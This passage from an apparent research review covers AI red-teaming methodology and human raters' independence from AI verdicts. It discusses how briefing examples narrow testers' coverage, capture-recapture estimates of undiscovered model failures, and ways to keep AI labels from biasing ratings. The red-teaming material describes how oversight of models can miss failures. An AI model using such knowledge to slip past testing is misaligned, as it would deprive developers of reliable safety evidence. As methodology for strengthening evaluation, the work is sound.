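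But the stories also resembled one another more. On Doshi and Hauser's 0-to-100 scale of similarity in meaning, access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These shifts are small, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among stories written without AI.

The least creative writers gained the most from the AI's ideas, and the most creative gained almost nothing. If red teaming works the same way, AI suggestions would help weak testers most, and a developer might do better to let its most inventive testers work without suggestions.

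Giving each team a different AI may not restore much variety. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked for unusual uses for common objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest, where 0 means no measurable difference. On a broader set of requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

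The closest evidence on red teaming comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 people looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant, both with and without AI help that included suggested test scenarios. With the help, the average success rate of people's attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person explored a wider range of attempts. But the suggestions could also narrow what people tried next.

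If the AI suggests the same three topics to all 71 people, each person explores more topics than before, but their findings overlap more, so the group may not search more widely. To measure the effect on a red team, researchers would need to compare how many different failures the group finds with and without suggestions.

### What red teams tell their testers

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's instructions to outside testers can describe the model's known strengths and limits, its existing safeguards and the risks to prioritise. Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while more structured exercises may specify the subjects and kinds of misuse to consider. This list does not include examples of past failures, but Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams can provide "early observations" when a company designs an external exercise, and these could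 steer testers in much the same way.

One team's findings can also shape later tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on those from red-teamers, then turned them into automated tests. Such tests are an easy way to check that old problems have not returned, but passing them is weak evidence about failures the original testers never thought of, however many prompts the tests contain.

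Red-teaming instructions vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human testers. Some instructions contained no examples, some suggested topics, and others included fully worked examples. Some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Readers of two such reports can't tell whether both teams started from the same material.

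Feffer and colleagues also rewrote instructions from five human exercises, including ones by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and gave them to AI testers. The testers succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The researchers had not assigned examples at random, so other differences between the instructions may explain part of the gap. They did not measure how varied the attempts were.

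The odds of success depended almost as much on the risk named in the instructions as on the model under test, typically varying by a factor of 1.24 between risk areas and 1.31 between models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". If a report lists few failures of some kind, that may mainly reflect what the testers were looking for.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

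The overlap between two teams' findings can give an estimate of how many failures both have missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use for estimating undiscovered software faults to 1992.

Suppose team A finds 40 failures, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A has found 12 of team B's 30 failures, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all failures, its 40 findings imply a total of 100. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is:

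*N* = *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> / *m*

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers each team found, *m* is the number both teams found, and *N* is the estimated total.

Now suppose both teams had seen the same examples, and this raised the overlap from 12 to 20.

| | No shared examples | Shared examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found by team A | 40 | 40 |
| Found by team B | 30 | 30 |
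| Found by both | 12 | 20 |
| Different failures found | 58 | 50 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated number still undiscovered | 42 | 10 |

The teams with shared examples found eight fewer failures in total, yet they appear to have found 83% of the model's failures instead of 58%. The estimate of total failures also looks more precise. With a standard correction for small counts, the 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129 without shared examples and from about 50 to 70 with them. If the model really has 100 failures, the narrower interval excludes the true total.

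Shared information can also raise the estimate. If team B reads team A's list and tries to avoid everything on it, the overlap might fall to 6, and the estimate would rise to 200.

The estimate is reliable only under four conditions:

- Finding a failure must not make one team more or less likely to find it because the other team has.
- All failures must be equally easy to find, at least for one of the teams.
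- The model must stay the same while both teams test it.
- The developer must be able to tell when two reports describe the same failure.

A large overlap between two red teams' findings doesn't prove that they shared information, because failures are rarely equally easy to find. Suppose 50 of 100 failures are easy and 50 are hard. Team A finds 35 easy ones and 5 hard ones, while team B finds 25 easy ones and 5 hard ones. If they search separately, they should have about 18 in common, nearly all of them easy. Estimating the total number of failures from that overlap gives about 67 instead of 100.

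Some problems can be much easier to find than others. The security company Snyk (2026) had AI models review the same code five times with identical instructions. Of the 161 reported problems that were not on Snyk's reference list, 80 appeared in only one review and 22 appeared in all five. If all the problems were equally easy to find, they would not cluster at both extremes like this, though some of the reports may have been false alarms.

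Deciding whether two failures are the same is also hard. The Scottish and Welsh errors could count as one failure or two, and broader categories produce more overlap. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes a similar problem in estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs. In one setting, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier produced 95% intervals that contained the true number only about 40% of the time, and nothing in the estimates revealed the problem.

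Experience with software inspection also suggests caution about capture-recapture estimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two red teams can therefore illustrate the problem, but a developer shouldn't use their overlap alone to decide that a model is ready for release.

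### When to share examples

Sharing known errors saves time, which matters because human red teaming is expensive. A team that doesn't know about the Scottish error may spend days rediscovering it. Examples also help testers search more deeply. Once the developer has corrected the advice for Scotland, it needs someone to try Wales and Northern Ireland, and to ask the Scottish question in different words. All the testers should see the example for this work, because the developer wants variants of it.

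Testers looking for unknown kinds of failure should start without examples and should differ from one another. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) notes that experts often find less varied failures than a crowd does, and that small groups can miss problems because no member has the relevant cultural background. Two teams of similar lawyers may find many of the same failures even if neither team has been briefed.

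Giving every tester a different example is a possible compromise, but the variety it creates may not last. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of five AI agents that looked for ways to make a small model resist misuse. Teams whose agents had five different starting ideas began with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally used families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams whose agents shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all the teams were using little more than one family. People may not converge as quickly, but a developer should check whether they do.

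A mix of briefed and unbriefed testers makes most sense when a model has known weaknesses and the developer also needs to find others, as is common before a release. The briefed testers can probe the known weaknesses while the unbriefed testers search freely. If the unbriefed testers find many failures in areas the briefing didn't cover, the briefing was too narrow. Any estimate of undiscovered failures should use only the overlap between the failures that unbriefed teams find.

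Splitting testers into briefed and unbriefed groups leaves fewer people for each job, so a small team with a single urgent question may do better to brief everyone or no one. Unbriefed testers may still share ideas they got from published reports about the model or from testing an earlier version.

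## What should raters be shown, and in what order?

Raters should judge an item before they see an AI's verdict on it. If they can't judge it without help, showing them evidence is safer than showing them a verdict, although in the most direct experiment on this question, evidence stopped helping once raters had more practice.

### Ten versions of a fact-checking task

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran that experiment at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked paid online raters whether individual sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one, so the researchers could compare the raters' judgments with those labels.

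The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common label, and took the share of valid runs that gave this label as the AI's confidence.

The AI labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while raters working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. On these sentences, people had the most to contribute and the AI's verdict was most likely to mislead them.

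Jain and colleagues then divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite labels. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other published averages.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
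|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and label | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and label did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this over-reliance, and showing the label with only a confidence score also caused it. A label on its own did not reliably lower accuracy. In a separate test, a bonus that doubled the pay of accurate raters did not reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and label.

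Search results with quotations selected by the AI helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who aren't shown that conclusion have to draw their own. Search results alone made no reliable difference, so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered.

This benefit is less certain than it looks. Evidence was the only one of nine displays with a statistically significant advantage over working alone (*p* = 0.023), and with nine comparisons, chance alone could produce at least one such result up to about a fifth of the time. The experiment could also have missed a loss of several percentage points on the sentences the AI got wrong.

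Raters who are shown evidence still depend partly on the AI, because it chooses what to quote. If it misses the one page that contradicts a sentence, every rater who relies on its selection may miss that page too.

The raters who saw two opposing outputs did not over-rely on the AI, but they also did not benefit when it was right. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not reliably below that of unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other display. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and neither side could reply to the other, so this was a weaker test of debate than the experiments where debaters answered each other.

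### Keeping human and AI ratings apart

A developer can also use an AI's ratings without showing them to raters. Jain and colleagues did this by routing each sentence to either the AI or people:

1. The AI labels every sentence and gives its confidence, which raters do not see.
2. The developer accepts the AI's label if its confidence is above a threshold, and sends the other sentences to people.
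3. The developer combines the two sets of labels after the people have finished.

With a threshold of 62%, the AI labelled 1,638 sentences and people labelled the other 280. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is easy to calculate:

gain = *q* × (*h* − *a*)

Here *q* is the share of items sent to people, *h* is their accuracy on those items and *a* is the AI's accuracy on the same items. People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI, so the gain was about 1.6 points. Routing by the AI's confidence therefore helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. There may be fewer such items as AI raters improve.

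When the people labelling the uncertain sentences also saw the AI's search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But their ratings were then no longer fully independent of the AI's, because the AI had selected evidence for them.

People never saw the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was confident, and it mislabelled about 125 of them. That is about three quarters of the roughly 167 errors left at 91.3% accuracy. A developer could look for such errors by sending a random 5% of the confident items to raters who don't see the AI's labels. In this dataset, that would be 82 sentences, containing about six of the AI's mistakes.

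Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences, where a developer would have to set the threshold in advance.

### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

Unassisted raters improved over the course of the project, from 75.1% accuracy on all the sentences in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in a later wave. In the later wave, they were right on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy on these sentences, and raters who saw the AI's full output, with its reasoning, label and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time.

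The table shows overall accuracy when people labelled the uncertain sentences by majority vote and the AI labelled the rest.

| Who labelled the uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Middle wave, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Last wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Last wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Last wave, with the AI's full output | 88.9% |

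The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% therefore overstates how much the evidence helped. Jain and colleagues opened the middle wave to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that practice may have helped. The last wave also had fewer votes per sentence, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Some of the "unassisted" raters in the last wave had probably used the AI's displays in earlier experiments, and we also don't know what they learned there. They may have become better at checking facts through practice, or they may have picked up the AI's way of checking them. Picking up the AI's method would be useful, but it would also make their judgement less independent of the AI.

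A developer who tests a display on new raters should test it again after a few weeks, because showing the full output might seem harmless at first but lower accuracy later.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Routing hides the AI's verdict from raters completely. If a developer wants raters to be able to use the verdict, the simplest safeguard is to ask for their own judgement before showing it.

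Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three designs meant to make them think first, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. They made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

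When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. But people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs only partly prevented the harm from wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no reliable difference to accuracy.

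Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short wait. It does suggest that the first judgement is worth keeping. If people who chose first did about as well as the average for the three designs, many must have chosen the right ingredient at first and switched after seeing the AI's suggestion. A developer who stored only their final choices would lose those right answers.

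Professionals changed their minds much less. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's findings together with each X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. These eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI.

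Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The difference is small partly because most findings were absent, and nearly everyone agreed about those. When the AI reported that a finding was present, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%.

Seeing the AI's answer first helped radiologists when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answer immediately were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. With so few radiologists, these differences are only suggestive.

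Order made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI reported one of these, radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed with it 67% of the time, and those who judged first agreed 65% of the time. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings. If so, judging first may matter most for routine items, which make up much of a rater's work.

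Other experiments have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first slightly improved predictions, and an earlier one of their own in which order had no detectable effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extended the comparison of forcing designs to AI-assisted writing. It warns that too little friction doesn't make people think, while too much tires them and may lower their performance.

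### How forensic scientists reveal information in stages

Forensic scientists have a more detailed version of this safeguard. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

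An examiner can ignore a confession, but cannot compare two samples without eventually seeing both. For DNA analysis, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed having a case manager hold back information and release it in a fixed order:

1. The analyst interprets the DNA from the crime scene without knowing anyone's DNA profile. This includes estimating how many people contributed to the sample and whether the test missed anything.
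2. The analyst records which profiles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim. The analyst then works out what the remaining DNA implies about an unknown person.
4. The analyst calculates how common matching profiles are in the population.
5. Only then does the case manager reveal the suspect's profile for comparison.

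The order prevents circular reasoning, in which an analyst uses the suspect's profile to interpret an unclear sample and then counts the resemblance as evidence against the suspect. A rater can make a similar mistake by using the AI's verdict to interpret an ambiguous answer and then treating that interpretation as confirmation of the verdict.

The original procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, therefore restricts changes. A laboratory could limit the number of changes, or let analysts add to their first interpretation but not delete from it.

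Dror and colleagues also suggest that analysts record how confident they are before the reveal. Revising a tentative judgement is easy to justify. If an analyst reverses a confident one, the laboratory could ask a second examiner, who hasn't seen the suspect's profile, to check the change.

A later version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, covers forensic decisions more generally. Experts receive only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns this version into a worksheet for real cases.

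The evidence for these procedures is weaker than the reasoning behind them. In letters published with the original proposal, Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA analysis, and Brent Ostrum objected that several of the supporting studies had tested students rather than examiners. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be unwise to assume DNA analysts are immune to an effect found in many other settings.

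In one experiment, revealing information in stages did not help. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, gave 308 people, mostly without relevant experience, the case of a fictitious sex offender. Participants filled in a standard scale for predicting reoffending, which put him at below-average risk. They then said whether they themselves would rate his risk higher, lower or the same.

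Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim. Of those who read these details before filling in the scale, 76% departed from its result, nearly always upwards, compared with 72% of those who read them afterwards and only 48% of those who never saw them.

Defenders of staged disclosure objected that irrelevant details should stay hidden altogether. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which information to use, so they probably often rely on irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere agree that researchers still need to test experts and other parts of the method, such as documenting changes.

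Participants who saw the details late still gave their final assessment after reading them, so the details could influence it. Similarly, hiding an AI's verdict from raters at first does little to make their judgements independent if the developer saves only the labels they give after seeing it.

### Record, reveal, record again

A rating platform could adapt the forensic procedure as follows:

1. The rater sees only what the task requires. For a preference label, this is the prompt and both answers. For a reference answer, it is the question alone.
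2. The rater records a judgement, a confidence level and a short reason, and the platform locks them.
3. If the rater needs help, the platform shows evidence without the AI's conclusion, and the rater records any change.
4. The platform reveals the AI's verdict and reasoning. The rater may change the judgement again and says what prompted the change.
5. The platform keeps every version. If a rater reverses a confident judgement, someone who hasn't seen the AI's verdict judges the item too.

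A developer can use different versions of a rater's judgement for different purposes, whereas a forensic laboratory eventually has to report one conclusion. The first judgement suits test sets and preference labels, but the last may be better for other training data if the AI is usually right.

Suppose a rater checks 100 pieces of legal advice, and an AI disagrees with 20 of the rater's verdicts. After seeing the AI's view, the rater changes 12 of those 20 verdicts, 8 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The final labels have four more correct answers than the first labels, but they also repeat four of the AI's mistakes that the first labels did not. A developer who kept only the final labels would see 8 disagreements with the AI instead of 20.

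Comparing the two versions measures what the reveal changed, but it may underestimate contamination in ordinary work. Someone who has already committed to an answer may resist the AI more than someone who, like the radiologists, sees its verdict immediately. Measuring the full effect would require a randomly chosen group that sees the AI's verdict from the start.

The rater may also misremember where parts of the second version came from. Working an AI's suggestion into a reference answer is the kind of creative work that led Perfect and Stark's students to claim other people's ideas. A week later, the rater may believe the suggestion was in the first draft, and only the locked copy can show whether it was.

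### What a first judgement cannot protect

Committing to an answer early can make raters more likely to keep it when it is wrong. The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's findings kept about 95% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side had to be right, and the published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements. However, radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately also rejected many of them, so early commitment explains only part of the reluctance to accept them.

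Strict limits on revision would make the problem worse. They are less necessary in rating work, because a developer who has saved the first judgement can let the rater revise it freely.

Two judgements may also take longer than one. Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference: radiologists who judged first averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, and the others averaged 191. But individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a substantial slowdown. The radiologists who judged first also found the AI less useful. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

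Raters paid per item might enter anything as their first judgement and think only after the reveal, which would make the saved first judgement useless. A platform could discourage this by including items with known answers and basing part of the pay on first judgements.

The most serious limit is that judging before seeing the AI's verdict protects the rating of the current item but not the rater's later standards. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people always answered before seeing the AI's view, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias. A rater who sees the AI's verdict after each of 50 items has seen 49 verdicts before judging the last one.

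If raters saw the AI's verdicts only after finishing a whole batch of 50, those verdicts couldn't influence their first judgements in that batch, though they could still influence the next one. To measure this influence, a developer could randomly assign some raters never to see the AI's verdicts, then compare their first judgements with those of the other raters each week.

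## Can warnings, source labels, records or fresh raters restore independence?

Raters who have never seen a model's output come closest to being independent of it, and nothing tested so far has reliably restored independence in raters who have seen it. Warnings help people who can check the AI's advice against a clear rule, but they seem to help little on matters of opinion. Source labels can inform a judgement but can also bias it. Records can show what a rater read or pasted without relying on the rater's memory, but not how it changed their thinking.

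### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) added a warning to their tissue-sample task. As before, participants classified 60 samples with an AI that consistently misclassified one kind, then 25 without it. They saw the warning once, before the AI gave any advice. In the first experiment, participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, they read only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

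| Experiment | AI on, no warning | AI on, warned | AI off, no warning | AI off, warned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First (123 students) | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second (198 online participants) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Third (165 online participants) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

Another 78 people in the third experiment never had the AI's help. They misclassified 4% of these samples in the first stage and 6% in the second.

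After the AI was turned off, warned people had error rates 9 to 14 points lower than unwarned people. In the third experiment, the warned group did not differ reliably from either the unwarned group or the people who had never used the AI, so we can't tell from that experiment alone how much the warning helped. Combining the published averages from all three experiments gives a reduction of about 12 points (95% interval about 6 to 17).

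The warning made almost no difference in the third experiment while the AI was still giving advice. It also had no detectable effect on the evenly mixed samples, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these samples in line with the AI's error, and unwarned people 66%.

Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't stop people from copying its mistakes. The unwarned students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the real 17%, yet made the most errors. A third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as the warning. Their error rates, 20% with the AI and 13% without it, fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

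### Discrediting the AI before or after people read it

A longer warning can make people trust AI less without making them rely less on what it wrote. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 people. Most read a misleading article, written largely by ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with such claims.

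Before reading an article, some people read a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not reliably reduce their agreement with the article's claims. A one-line disclaimer after the article, copied from ChatGPT's website, had no reliable effect on trust or agreement.

After reading the arguments, some people in the second experiment learned that fact-checkers had found them misleading, and read some criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced their agreement. People who received both the passage and the correction agreed least, and did not differ reliably from people who had never seen the misleading arguments. But each group had only about 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a small remaining influence. It is also unclear whether the correction worked better than the passage,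 because a direct comparison found no reliable difference.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read only the passage distrusted the AI but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. If so, a developer should tell raters about specific errors, for instance that a model's fourteen-day deadline has no basis in law. But a developer can only warn raters about errors it knows about, and it needs independent raters to find the others.

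### Why warnings fail to protect opinions

Warnings did not help in a study of AI writing assistants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team had more than 2,500 people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some used an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences and always favoured one side. Afterwards, their views were almost half a point closer to the AI's on a five-point scale than those of people without it, even if they had accepted none of the suggestions. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped", although his team had warned people about the AI's bias both before and after the task.

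Warnings may have worked for tissue samples and not for essays because someone who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the cells again and apply the rule. There is no such rule for judging a sentence about the death penalty, or for classifying the evenly mixed samples, where Vicente and Matute's warning had no detectable effect.

People may also see nothing suspicious in an AI's suggestions. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help in Naaman's study called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combined interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that writers often began evaluating the AI's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas. They did not notice its influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A warning to reject bad suggestions offers little protection if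 a reasonable one has already determined what the writer thinks about next.

A more pointed warning can weaken an AI's influence on opinions. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Those who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party changed their minds 28% less than those who read nothing. They also wrote and argued more. But nearly three quarters of the effect remained, and because ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, the warning made people less likely to learn something true.

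These studies differ in many other ways, so the explanation needs a direct test. A developer could warn a random subset of raters, then have all the raters judge some items that have a clear rule and some that don't.

Even a warning that helps is unlikely to eliminate source misattribution, since people in the laboratory experiments claimed other people's ideas as their own despite explicit instructions to leave those ideas out.

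### When should raters know that an AI wrote something?

A label that names the author could help raters identify the source later, if they notice and remember the label. The study of nutrition texts found that many readers did neither. Zindulka and colleagues suggest stronger cues, such as different colours or animations for AI text, but did not test them.

A label may also change the judgement. In an experiment in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), 556 people compared pairs of passages that told the same trivial story in the same style, such as a sonnet or Cockney slang. One passage in each pair came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other. The task, which 13 AI models also did, was to choose the passage that better matched the style.

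| Labels on the passages | People who chose the AI passage | AI judges that chose it |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels on the same passages made people choose the AI passages 13.7 percentage points more often. The effect on AI judges was 34.3 points, so replacing people with AI judges would not solve the problem if those judges could see the labels. Some of the effect on people may come from Queneau's fame, since the labels named him. Haverals and Martin also tried neutral labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with AI judges, whose bias remained about as large.

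Labels don't always bias people against AI. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people deferred more often to a partner they believed was an AI. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, naming ChatGPT instead of a human as the author did not reliably change how much people agreed with the article. A developer therefore can't correct for labels by adding a fixed number of points to the AI's score.

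Raters should not know who wrote each answer while they choose between answers or score them. The developer can still tell them that a batch may contain both human and AI text. A source label is more useful to raters who edit or fact-check a text. In *Human or machine?*, a study of how people edit translations, 93.3% of the 60 participants said that they check a text more carefully when they believe an AI wrote it. This result is self-reported, and the participants may not catch more errors.

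Raters who will later write reference answers have the most reason to know which material came from a model. If they must judge that material first, the platform can reveal the sources once their scores are final and keep a record in case they forget.

### What can a log record?

A log of AI contributions doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a text editor with GPT-4 in a side panel. The editor saves every prompt and reply. When a writer pastes in the AI's text, the editor highlights that text in orange and links it to the prompt that produced it.

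If the writer rewords a highlighted passage, the software removes the highlight and counts those words as the writer's own. Writers can mark text as "AI-influenced", but only by hand. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect such text automatically, by its similarity to the AI's replies and with a classifier for AI writing, but neither method was reliable enough.

Thirteen creative writers tested HaLLMark by writing one story with it and another with an ordinary chatbot, for 20 minutes each. Unedited AI text made up 3.5% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.7% of the others. However, writers asked the AI for new content about equally often in both conditions (6.3 and 5.7 times). One writer said seeing the highlights encouraged them to modify the AI's text. The writers may therefore have reworded more of the AI's ideas rather than used fewer of them. They marked only 3% of their text as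 AI-influenced.

If a rater rewords a passage to remove the highlight, their source memory could get worse, because people often claim ideas as their own after improving or rewording them. The log will also list the rater as the author.

A log for raters should therefore record what they have seen as well as what they paste. It could store each output shown on screen, when it appeared, and every draft the rater wrote. If a reference answer written on Friday recommends a fourteen-day deadline, a reviewer could search the outputs the rater saw on Monday for the same advice, even if the rater is sure the advice was their own.

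A match doesn't prove that the rater borrowed the idea. In the invented example used earlier to introduce contamination, 60 of 100 exposed raters and 35 of 100 unexposed raters included the deadline. If exposure never leads anyone to drop the idea, about 35 of those 60 would have included it anyway. Exposure would then explain only about 25 of the 60 matches, or 42%. So a log is more useful for choosing which answers an unexposed person should check than for deciding which ones to delete.

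Logs can't show whether a rater read an output or skimmed it, or whether the rater already had the idea in it but hadn't written it down. They also leave out chatbot conversations outside work. If a rater has gradually absorbed a standard from hundreds of answers, no single entry will reveal it. Zindulka and colleagues warn that AI's contributions to people's thinking are far harder to capture than its contributions to their text.

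### Fresh raters

A developer can avoid many of these problems by asking someone who hasn't seen the model's output. This means keeping separate pools of people to write reference answers and grading criteria, to rate outputs for training, and to evaluate the finished model. Medical researchers sometimes separate roles this way. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, the radiologists who established the correct answers for a set of chest X-rays could not take part in the test of whether AI helped others read them.

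There may be too few specialists to fill three pools, but having each specialist do the tasks in a strict order can give some of the same protection. For example, a tenancy lawyer could write reference answers first, then rate model outputs, and write no more reference answers on the same subjects after that.

Fresh raters have less practice, and the unassisted fact-checkers Jain and colleagues studied became more accurate during the project. Fresh raters could train on human-written answers with known mistakes, which would give them some practice without exposing them to the model.

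New raters are also fresh only in a limited sense. They may already use the same company's chatbot at home every day, and if they see an AI's verdicts, they may soon drift towards its bias, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's face task.

### Why a break may make the problem worse

Another option is to wait until raters have forgotten the model's output. Radiology researchers do something similar when they test the same readers on the same images with and without AI. They leave a gap between tests, called a washout period, so that readers don't answer from memory. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical regulator on software that marks possible abnormalities, recommends at least four weeks.

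Readers waited two weeks between readings in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, and its researchers acknowledged that the readers might have recognised some cases. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, readers waited more than six months.

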